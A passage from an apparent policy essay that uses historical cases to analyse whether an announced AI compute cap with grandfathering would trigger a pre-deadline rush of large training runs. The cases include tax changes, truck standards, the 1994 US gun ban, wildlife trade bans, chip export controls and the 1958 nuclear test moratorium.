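Evidence on actual investment is mixed. Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, estimate that climate policies reduced listed oil and gas companies' investment by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019. Adolfsen, Heissel and colleagues, in *Burn now or never?*, find that fossil fuel firms with greater exposure to climate change raised their investment after the 2015 Paris Agreement, mostly in their traditional business. The studies may disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Adolfsen and colleagues compare more and less exposed firms after one event, so their result doesn't show whether investment rose across the industry. *Climate policies and the extractive investments of oil and gas firms* (2026) still describes the evidence on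 how climate policy affects extraction as scarce.

For AI, the fall in investment would probably be smaller. A coal plant is nearly worthless if nobody may burn coal, but a company can also use its training chips to serve customers, and it would need chips to run its exempted models. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so their owner has less to fear than the owner of a new oil field from a rule that starts in five years. A cap could still discourage companies from building data centres mainly for a single enormous training run, especially if construction would take up most of the notice period.

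### Why computing time is different from oil

Sinn's argument depends on owners holding back oil they could sell today. They hold it back because a barrel sold now can't be sold later, but an expected tax makes keeping it less attractive. Computing time can't be saved this way, because leaving a chip idle for an hour today doesn't give its owner an extra hour tomorrow. Companies therefore have no reserve to release when governments announce a cap.

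Before a limit on fossil fuels takes effect, owners offer more fuel, which lowers its price and encourages people to burn it. Before a compute cap, developers would instead bid for a roughly fixed number of chips, which would raise rental prices and discourage some of the rush. Much higher rental prices for the months before the cutoff than for the months after it would be a sign of a surge.

A developer can hold back a training run. Suppose a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs $3 billion today. At the rate of algorithmic progress that the MIRI draft assumes, an equally good model would cost $1 billion next year. The model would earn $5 billion if launched now and $3.5 billion if launched in a year. Waiting would yield a profit of $2.5 billion, compared with $2 billion for training now, so the company waits.

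Now suppose governments announce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP that starts within the year. Next year's run would be illegal because it would take about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company can have $2 billion now or nothing later, so it trains now. Like Sinn's oil owner, it acts early because the policy has removed the reward for waiting. The cap could also make its model more valuable by holding back rivals, which would give it another reason to hurry.

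### An announcement effect without scarcity

One version of the green paradox does not depend on a limited stock of fuel, and it fits AI better. *Announcing Climate Policy* (Smulders, Tsur and Zemel, 2010) models an economy in which fossil energy is always available at a constant cost, so nobody gains by conserving it for later. When the government announces the date on which a carbon tax will start, households expect more expensive energy to reduce production and their incomes. They save more now to avoid a sudden drop in consumption when the tax begins. Their savings pay for additional machines and buildings, which need energy, so fossil fuel use rises until the tax starts.

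The result depends on a condition:

v × σ < 1

Here v is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, and σ measures how readily households shift consumption between years when the return on saving changes. If v is a third and σ is 0.5, their product is about 0.17. Smulders and colleagues consider the condition true for any realistic values. The effect also occurs if households don't know when the tax will start, provided they think it has the same chance of starting at any moment.

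The proof doesn't transfer directly, because an AI company has no household budget to smooth. But a company can train a model before the cap and use it for years afterwards, as owners can with the machines in the climate model. AI training is also more closely linked to the restricted activity, because building a large model early requires the training that the cap will forbid, whereas the extra machines increase energy use only as a side effect. Smulders and colleagues show that such an effect is possible without scarcity, but they do not estimate its size, even for energy.

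Early training may also do more lasting harm than early emissions. Each ton of carbon dioxide adds a little to global warming, so deep cuts later can make up for a surge, but later cuts in training could not undo the creation of a single dangerous model. A short-term rise in training, the weak form of the paradox, could therefore be enough to defeat a compute cap.

Sinn points out that an oil owner who fears losing the field in a revolution sells faster, because money in a foreign bank is safer than oil in the ground. By contrast, an AI developer that fears losing its model to a rollback has less reason to rush to train it before the cap.

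## Early responses to announced tax and subsidy changes

The climate studies mostly had to infer early responses from fuel prices. Responses to tax and subsidy changes are better recorded, because tax offices and dealers know what people sold and when. People often rush to beat an announced tax rise, usually by doing a little earlier what they would have done anyway. With this retiming, activity later falls by as much as it rose, so the total stays the same. But a deadline can also lead people to do things they would otherwise never have done.

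### Comparing the surge with the shortfall

To tell retiming from a lasting addition, economists compare the extra activity before the date with the missing activity after it. Suppose shops sell 100 boilers a month, and in October the government announces a boiler tax that starts on 1 January. Sales might develop in either of these ways:

| Month | All retiming | Half retiming |
|---|---|---|
| October | 100 | 100 |
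| November | 120 | 120 |
| December | 160 | 160 |
| January | 40 | 70 |
| February | 80 | 90 |
| March | 100 | 100 |

The shops sell 80 extra boilers before the tax. If they sell 80 fewer than normal after it, the whole surge came from people buying earlier. If they sell only 40 fewer, the other 40 boilers were a lasting addition to total sales.

Real cases are harder to measure because the tax also reduces sales. If sales eventually settle at 90 a month, a researcher who keeps comparing them with the old 100 will overstate the shortfall from early buying by 10 boilers every month. A researcher who stops counting too soon may understate it, since some buyers may have brought forward purchases they had planned for years later.

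### Shares, stock options and salaries

In September 1986 the US Congress passed a tax reform that raised the top rate on long-term capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, from 20% to 28% at the start of 1987. *Tax-Induced Trading* (Bolster, Lindsey and Mitrusi, 1989) points out that investors had nearly four months after the act passed to sell at the old rate. *Tax Reform and Realizations of Capital Gains in 1986* (Burman, Clausing and O'Hare, 1994) used the US tax authority's records of asset sales to test a model of how taxpayers respond to a rate they know is temporary, and found a dramatic response that broadly fitted the model.

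Americans reported about $172 billion in capital gains in 1985, $328 billion in 1986, just before the tax rate rose, and $148 billion in 1987. Gains in 1986 were $156 billion above the 1985 level, but gains in 1987 were only $24 billion below it, so any drop that offset the 1986 surge must have come mostly in later years. Gains did stay below their 1985 level into the 1990s, though the higher tax rate would have reduced them anyway. Some of the 1986 sales probably didn't replace later ones, because some sellers would otherwise have kept their shares for life, and American heirs owe no tax on gains from before the owner's death.

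Executives reacted similarly before 1993, when the top rate of federal income tax rose from 31% to 39.6%. Many held stock options, which let them buy company shares at a fixed price. The profit counts as income in the year the holder uses the option, and executives can choose that year. They could expect an increase once Bill Clinton, who had promised to tax high earners more, won the presidency in November 1992. Congress passed it in August 1993 and applied it retroactively from January. Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner, was among those who took their option profits in 1992.

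Austan Goolsbee's *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?* followed the pay of several thousand executives from 1991 to 1995. At the top rate, an executive kept 69 cents of each extra dollar before the tax increase and 60.4 cents after it, a drop of 12.5%. Goolsbee estimated a short-run elasticity above one, which means that taxable income fell by more than 12.5%. After a year the elasticity was at most 0.4, equivalent to a fall of no more than 5%, and was probably closer to zero. Almost all of the initial fall came from executives changing when they took their pay. A small group of people accounted for as much as 20% of the change in wages and salaries among the million richest taxpayers, and one person for more than 2%. Large training runs are concentrated among even fewer companies, so one company's decision could determine whether a surge happened.

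Executives don't always respond this way. *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, by Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman, reproduced Goolsbee's result for 1993 but found no such shifting around other tax reforms.

The British government announced in 2009 that income above £150,000 would be taxed at 50% from April 2010, up from 40%. Many high earners, such as people who own their companies, can decide when to pay themselves. According to BBC News' *Budget 2012* (2012), the tax authority, HMRC, estimated that people above the threshold would have had a total income of about £107 billion in the first year of the new rate without the change, compared with the £87 billion they did have. HMRC attributed £16 billion to £18 billion of the difference, or 80% to 90%, to people taking income earlier to avoid the new rate. On those figures, the remaining £2 billion to £4 billion was a more lasting response.

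The split depends on HMRC's model of what people would have earned, which is hard to check. Incomes above the threshold recovered only to £94 billion in the second year, according to *Effect of the additional rate of income tax on receipts* by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's fiscal watchdog. Weak investment income and trouble in the financial sector could explain some of the weak recovery. The OBR expects that the lasting effect of the 50% rate will always be very difficult to estimate, because the early announcement led people to shift so much income. The OBR's *The additional rate of income tax* notes that the government's March 2010 costing of the tax made no allowance for income brought forward.

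### Slemrod's ranking of responses

The economist Joel Slemrod ranked the ways people respond to taxes. The timing of transactions responds most. Financial and accounting arrangements come next, for instance when a business owner reports profits on a personal tax return instead of the company's. Real activity, such as how much people work or invest, responds least. In the NBER Reporter (2002), Slemrod applies this ranking to the increase in income that rich Americans reported after the 1986 tax reform. Most of the increase came from timing and, above all, from moving income between the corporate and personal tax systems, and little came from extra work.

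The ranking fits differences in the cost of hurrying, C in the condition for a rush. Selling shares in December instead of January costs almost nothing, and the seller can buy them back the next day. Earning more by working means giving up time, and a company may need new equipment to produce more. The ranking therefore suggests that early responses should be smaller when somebody has to build something.

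### Trucks and electric cars

Heavy trucks are a useful test because factories have to build them. The United States has repeatedly tightened pollution limits for new diesel trucks while letting owners keep older ones, much like grandfathering. The new engines cost more, and buyers worried that they would be less reliable. Lam and Bausell (2007) studied North American truck production from 1992 to 2003, during which the government brought forward a standard planned for 2004. They found that factories built 20% to 23% more trucks in the six months before the new deadline. Early buying may explain the increase, though they note that truck operators may also have been reacting to other uncertainties.

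A stricter standard followed in 2007. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reported that many buyers had moved purchases from 2007 to 2006, while dealers stocked up on trucks with the old engines. Industry analysts estimated about 55,000 early purchases. NADA, the car and truck dealers' association, cites a survey figure of 104,077, but dealers have an interest in making new standards look disruptive.

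Environmental groups have the opposite interest. Three of them commissioned a study by the consultancy ERM (2022), which compared heavy vehicles with cars and light trucks around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014. ERM found no evidence of an effect on manufacturing jobs and attributed the 2007 sales pattern to causes other than the standard. Kenny Vieth, an analyst at the forecasting company ACT Research, called this nonsense, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental group says no evidence of truck prebuys*. Judging by trade reports from the time, buyers probably rushed in 2006, but the estimates differ too much to establish how many.

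Vieth agrees that nobody should have expected a rush to buy trucks before 2014. In Heavy Duty Trucking, Vieth explains that a new truck cost about $6,000 more that year but would save a typical operator some 2,900 gallons of fuel annually. The operator was better off waiting. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it expected new methods to let it train a better model under the cap than it could by rushing to train before the cap took effect.

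The most recent case is the end of the US tax credit of up to $7,500 for electric cars. The government announced in July 2025 that the credit would end on 30 September, and sales reached records in August and September, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Record EV sales in the US as tax credit disappears* (2025). EIA's *Hybrid sales rise while battery electric sales remain lower* (2026) reports that fully electric cars made up 12% of new cars and light trucks sold in September 2025 and 6% in the first nine months of 2026.

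Sales of electric cars reached 438,487 in the third quarter of 2025, almost 30% more than a year earlier (Automotive Fleet, 2025). They fell to 234,000 in the next quarter (Cox Automotive, 2026) and fell again, by less, in early 2026 (Cox Automotive, 2026). By the autumn, they had recovered only partly (Cox Automotive, *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise*, 2026). The table compares each quarter with the same season before the rush, using earlier figures calculated from the percentage changes in these reports.

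| Quarter | Sales (thousands) | Same season before the rush | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 438 | 338 | +100 |
| Q4 2025 | 234 | 366 | −132 |
| Q1 2026 | 216 | 296 | −80 |
| Q2 2026 | 248 | 312 | −64 |
| Q3 2026 | 263 | 338 | −75 |

The surge was about 100,000 cars, and the shortfall over the next four quarters was about 350,000. Retiming can explain only about 100,000 of the missing sales, because buyers could not have brought forward more purchases than they made. Losing the credit also made the cars more expensive for buyers. UC Davis' *The EV Cliff Arrived on Schedule, But Not Just Buyers Ran Away* (2026) estimates, partly from a survey, that this reduces sales by 15% to 20%. Applied to the whole country, that would explain roughly 200,000 to 260,000 of the missing sales. The remaining 90,000 to 150,000 would be about enough for the entire surge to have been retiming. But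 UC Davis also attributes about half of the fall in California to carmakers, which cancelled models and cut supply. It is therefore uncertain how much of the surge was retiming, even with good sales figures for a full year afterwards.

The cases fit Slemrod's ranking. Capital gains nearly doubled in 1986, while electric car sales rose by 30% and truck production by 20% to 23%. Investors avoided an extra tax of only eight cents per dollar of profit, whereas the car credit could be worth more than a tenth of the car's price. The comparison is rough because the 1986 figure covers a whole year and the others cover three to six months.

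A large training run is real activity, so the ranking suggests a smaller response than in 1986. It also suggests that developers would first turn to easier methods, such as declaring a half-finished model complete just before the cutoff. But the ranking comes from taxes, which only make an activity more expensive, whereas a cap would forbid large runs altogether. The truck and car figures therefore do not set an upper limit on how many developers would try to complete a run before it took effect.

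### Whether a hurried training run is retiming

Comparing the surge before a policy change with the shortfall after it doesn't work for a cap. A cap stops large runs on the day it takes effect, whether or not anyone hurried, so researchers can't use the shortfall to tell how much of the surge came from runs moved earlier. They would have to compare what developers did with what those developers had planned before the announcement.

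Suppose a developer plans one run of 10²⁷ FLOP in each of the years 2028, 2029 and 2030. Early in 2028, governments announce a permanent cap of 10²⁵ FLOP that starts in January 2029 and exempts existing models. The number of large runs could be:

| | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cap, developer doesn't hurry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cap, developer hurries | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

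The announcement is better judged against a cap with no rush than against no cap, because that comparison isolates the effect of the rush. The cap would have prevented the developer's 2029 run, so doing it in 2028 is a lasting addition, and the developer keeps the model. Compared with a world without a cap, the developer has only moved the run from 2029 to 2028.

The rush may only make the extra model's abilities arrive sooner than they otherwise would. At the rate of algorithmic progress that the MIRI draft assumes, other developers could match the model after 4.2 years while staying within the cap, so the rush would bring its abilities forward by about four years, or longer if the treaty also held back research into algorithms.

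If the cap were temporary, more of the effect would be a change in when training runs happen. Suppose the cap ends after 2030, and a developer that didn't hurry would train its model in 2031. If it hurries, it has the same model about two years sooner and can skip the 2031 run, so the total number of runs may not change.

Retiming is a fairly minor problem for a tax office. The OBR puts the one-off cost of people in Britain taking income early at around £1 billion. Having a model two years early could matter much more if the cap was meant to give researchers that time to make powerful models safe. As an invented example, suppose a model of this size has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and that safety research during the pause would remove the danger. Having the model two years early then adds a risk of about 2%. Under a permanent cap without such a breakthrough, the risk from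 an extra model would be about 4% over the 4.2 years before others could match it, or 18% over twenty years if nobody could. These figures depend entirely on the assumed 1%, but they show how retiming can be serious even though it is less harmful than a lasting addition.

A temporary cap would also create a second date to plan around. After the British government announced that the 50% rate would fall to 45% in April 2013, the OBR estimates that high earners delayed income that carried about £1.7 billion in tax until the new tax year. AI developers that knew when a cap would end could likewise prepare large runs in advance and start them when it ended.

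## Stockpiling before bans on guns, wildlife and AI chips

After stricter pollution limits for trucks took effect in the United States, factories could still build new trucks, but at a higher price. A ban stops new production. If it exempts goods made earlier, those become the only ones people can legally buy, and they may stay in use for decades. Makers and buyers therefore have a reason to stockpile before the ban begins, as AI developers would under a cap with grandfathering.

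### The American assault weapons ban of 1994

On 13 September 1994, the United States banned the manufacture and sale of certain semiautomatic guns with military features, which the law called assault weapons. It also banned most magazines that hold more than ten rounds. The ban was to last ten years, and it exempted every gun and magazine made before that day. The law took effect as soon as it was enacted, but Congress had debated it in public for months, and several states had passed their own bans since 1989.

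Gun makers raised production in the months before the 1994 US assault weapons ban took effect. *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (Roth and Koper, 1999), a study for the US Department of Justice, compared gun makers' output in 1994 with their average for the previous five years, using figures they reported to the government.

| Maker or type | Average per year, 1989–1993 | 1994 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
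| Intratec pistols | 33,578 | 102,682 | 3.1 |
| AR-15 rifles (several makers) | 38,511 | 66,042 | 1.7 |
| SWD and MAC guns | 10,508 | 14,380 | 1.4 |
| AA Arms pistols | 6,561 | 17,280 | 2.6 |
| Calico guns | 1,979 | 3,194 | 1.6 |
| All of these | 91,137 | 203,578 | 2.2 |
| Lorcin and Davis pistols (not banned) | 282,603 | 184,139 | 0.65 |

The makers produced about 112,000 more guns than in an average year, which more than doubled their usual output. Intratec made about 69,000 of the extra guns. Output of the cheap Lorcin and Davis pistols, which the ban didn't cover, fell by a third, so a general boom in gun sales can't explain the surge.

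The figure of 112,000 is probably too high, though. It includes some modified guns that makers produced legally after the ban began. Production had also been growing for several years, so a five-year average is a low baseline. Koper, Woods and Roth (2004), in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, found that output of assault pistols rose by 69% between 1990–1991 and 1993–1994, compared with 47% for all handguns, while output of AR-15 rifles rose by 81%, compared with 22% for all rifles. Assault weapon output still grew faster than gun output overall, but the contrast for pistols is smaller than in the table.

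### Why the makers overproduced

Dealers and collectors expected the exempted guns to become valuable collectors' items, and makers increased production to profit from the higher prices. Roth and Koper collected prices from advertisements in *Shotgun News*, a national magazine. In the year before the ban, AR-15 prices at least doubled and SWD pistol prices rose by about 47%, while Lorcin and Davis pistol prices hardly changed.

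They were wrong about the prices. AR-15s fell back to roughly their 1992 price once the ban took effect, and SWD pistols lost about 20% in the following year. Assault rifle prices fell more slowly in the annual figures from a dealers' price guide. In Koper and colleagues' analysis, they were still almost a third higher in 1995 than in 1993, and returned to their earlier level in 1996. Annual prices for assault pistols barely moved, so the speculation in pistols must have been brief.

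Prices fell partly because makers had produced more guns than collectors wanted. A maker that doubled its output could expect high prices only if its rivals didn't do the same. Prices also fell because the law was easy to design around. It covered named models, exact copies and guns with two or more listed features, so a maker could remove a flash hider and a bayonet mount and keep selling almost the same rifle. Intratec sold a modified pistol called the AB-10, short for "After Ban".

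The makers overestimated V, the value of having an exempted product in the condition for a rush. They still rushed, because their decision depended only on what they expected V to be. AI developers could make the same mistake. Each might carry out a large run on the assumption that its model would be one of very few, and learn only after training that several rivals had done the same or that a model trained within the cap was nearly as good.

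Sales after the ban indicate how well the legal versions substituted for the banned guns. Production of assault pistols and their legal versions fell by 80% between 1993–1994 and 1996–1997. Overall handgun production fell by 47% over the same period, partly because crime was falling, so the ban explains only some of the drop in assault pistols. Production of AR-15-type rifles fell by 51%, while other rifles sold better than before. AR-15-type production then more than doubled by 1999–2000. Buying before the ban may have satisfied demand for a few years, after which buyers accepted the modified rifles.

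### What the exempted stock did to the ban

Americans already owned at least 1.5 million assault weapons when the ban began. The extra production of 1994 added at most about 7% to that. The exemption for existing weapons would have left a very large stock in use even if manufacturers had not rushed to make more before the ban.

The stock of exempted magazines was even larger. About 25 million guns had large magazines in 1994, and the industry estimated that another 25 million exempted magazines were available for sale in 1995. Importers could also bring in foreign magazines made before the cutoff, and brought in 4.7 million between 1995 and 2000, so the exempted stock in the country grew during the ban. A national compute cap would have the same weakness if it let companies import models that foreign developers had trained before the cutoff.

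While prices were high, the guns from the surge went to dealers and collectors, and at first they seem to have stayed there rather than reaching criminals. Police requests to trace assault weapons found in investigations fell by 20% from 1994 to 1995. Total trace requests fell by 11%, so Roth and Koper attribute a drop of only 9% to 10% to the ban. They expected that the stockpiled guns might later reach criminals through theft or private sales as prices fell, but thefts of assault weapons had not risen by the spring of 1996.

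The longer study found that the decline lasted. In six cities, assault weapons' share of gun crimes fell by between 17% and 72% after the ban, but they had been used in only about 2% of gun crimes before it. Large magazines mattered more, since guns with them accounted for 14% to 26% of gun crimes. Criminals' use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s, which Koper and colleagues attribute to the immense stock of exempted magazines. They could not credit the ban with any of the decline in gun violence, and wrote that its effects were "still unfolding" almost ten years after it began. Congress let it expire a few months later.

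A law can thus expire before its exempted stock is gone. There may be no existing AI models above a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, so the models trained during the notice period would be the entire exempted stock, whereas the guns made in 1994 were a small addition to an existing stock. A rush would therefore undermine such a high cap more than it undermined the gun ban. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be more like the gun ban, because dozens of models have already passed that level.

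Discussion alone might set off a rush, as with the US climate bill. Koper and colleagues warn that if Congress merely discussed extending the ban to new models, their prices and production would probably rise.

### Endangered species before trade bans

The gun makers could build as many rifles as they had parts for. Wildlife traders draw on a population that may take decades to recover, so a brief surge in trade can do lasting damage.

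The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) bans most cross-border commercial trade in species on its strictest list, Appendix I. Member governments vote on additions at a conference every two or three years. According to ENN's *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade*, Philippe Rivalan of the University of Paris-Sud and colleagues found in a 2007 commentary in *Nature* that a ban takes 240 to 420 days to come into force. They also found that trade in the species tends to rise in the meantime as traders try to beat the deadline.

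Kleinmann's tortoise, a small species from the Mediterranean coast of Egypt and Libya, is an extreme case. Traders sold about 2,800 of them in 1994, the year before a ban took effect. That equaled half the estimated adult population, according to The Wire Science's *Are Wildlife Trade Bans Doing the Opposite of What They Intend?*.

Susan Mainka of the World Conservation Union disputed that delays always cause a spike. She told the Associated Press that governments had made many proposals about elephants since 1989 without similar responses in illicit trade. This only partly answers Rivalan, because traders who ship animals before the deadline are usually trading legally. Still, the tortoise may not be typical. Traders who have seen many proposals may also have stopped expecting the next one to lead to anything. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a low value of q, the chance that a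 cap takes effect.

Unlike gun prices, some wildlife prices rose after bans. Rivalan and colleagues report that the price of rhino horn rose by 400% on the South Korean market within two years of the ban, and poaching of black rhinos increased. AR-15 makers produced legal substitutes by removing a part from their rifles, but nobody could do this with rhino horn. Someone who had stockpiled horn before the ban could have sold it at a large profit.

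CITES members considered the risk of stockpiling in 1985, when one government proposed that if a species moved to a stricter list, each specimen should stay under the rules that applied when its owner acquired it. Another government objected that this would "encourage excessive taking and stock-piling". The members voted 37 to 3 to apply the rules in force at the time of trade instead, according to CITES's *Implications of the transfer of a species to Appendix I* (2019). They dropped that wording when they simplified the resolution in 2004. After the pangolin ban of 2017, a dispute arose over stocks of pangolin parts, and the CITES secretariat recommended returning to the 1985 reading.

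That rule removes the reward for hoarding goods to export after the ban, but it can't prevent a rush to sell, because it doesn't cover a tortoise that reaches a foreign buyer before the ban starts. CITES therefore also asks governments to prevent excessive acquisition between the vote and the start of a ban. TRAFFIC's *CITES COP19 Decisions and listings come into force* repeated this request to members after a later conference. An AI rule that applied when a company used a model, regardless of when it was trained, would work better than the wildlife rule in one respect. Most of a model's value comes from using it after the cap begins, so the developer couldn't collect its reward before the deadline as a tortoise seller can.

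### New Zealand's same-day restriction

A government can act quickly if it already has the legal power to do so, as New Zealand's did in 2019. On Friday 15 March, a gunman killed dozens of people at two mosques in Christchurch. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern promised on Saturday morning to tighten the gun laws, and sales at gun shops jumped within hours. *'Panic buying' of guns ahead of ban* (Walters and Reid, 2019) reported the jump, but nobody had confirmed its size by Monday, according to The Leader's *Kiwis asked to consider handing in guns*. By then Trade Me, the country's largest online marketplace, had said it would stop selling semiautomatic guns.

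New Zealand's government announced its restriction on semiautomatic guns on Thursday 21 March 2019 and put it into force at three o'clock that afternoon. New Zealand Police's *Police announce process to hand over reclassified MSSAs* (2019) explains that an order under the existing Arms Act moved most semiautomatic guns into a class that already required a special licence, so ordinary licence holders could no longer buy them. In a release carried by Scoop, *NZ bans military style semi-automatics and assault rifles*, the government said the change would not lead to stockpiling because it took effect immediately. The order gave Parliament time to pass the full ban, which replaced the order on 12 April.

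Buyers still had five days between Ardern's promise and the restriction, but the order kept them from stockpiling during the three weeks that Parliament needed to legislate.

Unlike the United States in 1994, New Zealand also removed the existing stock by buying back the newly banned guns. Owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns by February 2020, according to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police* (2020). The government had paid NZ$102 million in compensation by the end of 2019. Anyone who bought a semiautomatic gun in the rush could at best get the money back.

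Police estimated before the buyback that people owned between 55,000 and 240,000 of the guns, so owners may have given up nearly all of them or only a quarter. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* could not judge compliance because nobody knew how many guns there had been. A government that wanted to withdraw exempted AI models would face the same difficulty unless it had registered them before the cap.

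### AI chips before export controls

The closest case to AI training is the trade in the chips used for it. Since 2022 the US government has repeatedly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Each rule covered new sales, so Chinese companies could keep using the chips they had already received.

The first restriction on Nvidia's best chips came without warning. Nvidia disclosed in a filing on 31 August 2022 that the US government now required a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, which put about $400 million of that quarter's sales at risk. Nvidia then made slower versions, the A800 and H800, that stayed just within the limits. By the following summer, Chinese companies expected the US government to restrict those too. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery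 that year and another $4 billion of chips for 2024.

The government published the expected rule on 17 October 2023, with 30 days' notice. Six days later it told Nvidia that the restriction applied to its chips at once. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia had been trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the original deadline, and that more than $5 billion of orders were now in doubt. Nvidia's quarterly filings give its revenue from China, including Hong Kong:

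| Quarter ending | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $1.6 billion | $7.2 billion | 22% |
| July 2023 | $2.7 billion | $13.5 billion | 20% |
| October 2023 | $4.0 billion | $18.1 billion | 22% |
| January 2024 | $1.9 billion | $22.1 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's sales were growing just as fast outside China because of the boom that followed ChatGPT, and China's share didn't rise, so the surge in the second column isn't clear evidence of stockpiling. The figures include chips for video games, so they could hide a modest shift. The most likely reason China's share didn't rise is that Chinese companies ordered many more chips than the already busy factories could supply. Intratec could triple its output of pistols in a year, while Nvidia's suppliers needed much longer to add capacity for advanced chips.

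Even so, the chips that did arrive helped Chinese companies keep developing large models. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2023 that the company had enough H800s to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. It released the model in December 2024, more than a year after the United States stopped sales of the chip to China.

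Buyers also stocked up on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were buying extra from Samsung because they expected new restrictions. It also reported that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. The United States announced the restrictions on 2 December and applied them from 31 December. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had obtained 13 million units before the ban, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips. If that estimate is right, memory is the clearest case of successful stockpiling.

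The next restriction, on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia was selling to China, also came without notice. The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025. Fear of a ban probably drove some of these orders, and new demand after DeepSeek's success drove others. On 9 April, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, but the abrupt start stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion, and it wrote off $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

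The AI Diffusion rule, by contrast, gave buyers about four months' notice. The US government published it in January 2025 and planned to enforce it from 15 May, but withdrew it two days before that deadline. The rule would have limited the number of advanced chips that most countries could import, including some, such as India and Switzerland, that had faced no limit before. Nvidia's total revenue shows little sign of a rush. It grew by 12% in each of the quarters to January and April, and by 6% in the quarter to July. Buyers in the affected countries could still have taken chips that would otherwise have gone to American companies, which the total wouldn't show. The H20 orders from the same months are not evidence about this rule, because it didn't restrict that chip.

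The chip cases suggest that a hardware shortage can limit a surge before a compute cap, even when buyers are desperate. However, a shortage limits training less than it limits chip sales, because an AI company can move chips it already has from experiments to one large run.

### Why one model can do more than a stock of rifles

A gun maker that wants 100,000 exempted rifles has to build each one, but the owner of an exempted AI model can copy the file at almost no cost. If a company used 100,000 chips for a hurried training run, and each working copy of the finished model needed eight chips, it could then run 12,500 copies on the same chips, and more whenever it bought more hardware.

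The number of rushed training runs is a poor guide to the harm they could do, so a policy that only reduces the rush would work far better for guns than for AI. If gun makers had produced a tenth as many extra guns in 1994, the surge would have added a tenth as much to the stock. But if nine of ten AI companies planning to rush gave up, the tenth could still supply every customer in the world or let a dangerous model escape.

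Copying also makes an exempted model a riskier investment than an exempted rifle. Rival rifle makers can sell only the guns they have built, which limits how far the price falls. Two companies with equally good models could each serve the whole market, given enough chips, and might undercut each other until they earned little more than the cost of running the models. Developers that foresaw this would have less reason to hurry. But they might not foresee it, just as gun makers in 1994 didn't foresee their glut, and a state that wanted a model for military use wouldn't care what it could sell for.

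## Nuclear tests and weapons transfers before treaties took hold

Governments have hurried to beat arms control deadlines, much as gun makers hurried to beat the 1994 ban. Nuclear testing is the best comparison with AI. Like a large training run, a nuclear test is expensive, takes months to prepare and produces something lasting, in this case a proven warhead design and data for the next one. No test ban has required governments to give these up, so every ban has in effect grandfathered them. The dates and approximate yields of most tests are also public. Yield is the size of an explosion, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions).

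### The moratorium of 1958

On 22 August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union stopped too. The suspension would start on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were to begin, so the US weapons laboratories had ten weeks' notice.

John McCone chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests. About a week after the announcement, he told Eisenhower that the commission had reviewed its needs "in light of the anticipated test suspension" (McCone, *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, 1958). It wanted nine tests in Nevada before the deadline, six of them already planned for the autumn. It also wanted up to seven safety tests, which check that a weapon won't produce a nuclear explosion if its ordinary explosives go off by accident. Eisenhower agreed on 29 August, but the programme, called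 Hardtack II, kept growing. The later figures come from the Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1958) and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hardtack II*.

| Stage | Weapons tests | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Already planned for the autumn | 6 | as needed |
| McCone's request in late August | 9 | up to 7 |
| Approved later | 15, plus 1 in reserve | 10 to 12 |
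| Carried out, 12 September to 30 October | 19 | 18 |

The deadline therefore seems to have added about thirteen weapons tests to the six already planned. One more device, Adams, hung armed from a balloon over the Nevada desert on the last night before the deadline. A crew lowered and disarmed it shortly after midnight.

The added tests were mostly small. Five of the nine in McCone's request were below one kiloton, and the largest was 20 kilotons. McCone and Eisenhower also dropped a large missile warhead test in the Pacific that the Defense Department had wanted.

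The rush had begun well before August. By late 1957 a moratorium looked likely, and according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Atomic Energy Commission and its laboratories asked for an unprecedented number of tests for the following year. Meade (2022), in *Hardtack I*, writes that Eisenhower reluctantly allowed 35 tests in the Pacific between April and August, in the hope that they would provide enough data to keep weapons development going. The United States held 77 tests in 1958, compared with 32 in 1957 and none in 1959 or 1960. But the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes the increase partly to the moratorium and partly to an arms race that was accelerating anyway. The thirteen added tests are better evidence of the deadline's effect than the annual total, because the earlier plan shows what the laboratories would have done that autumn without the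 deadline.

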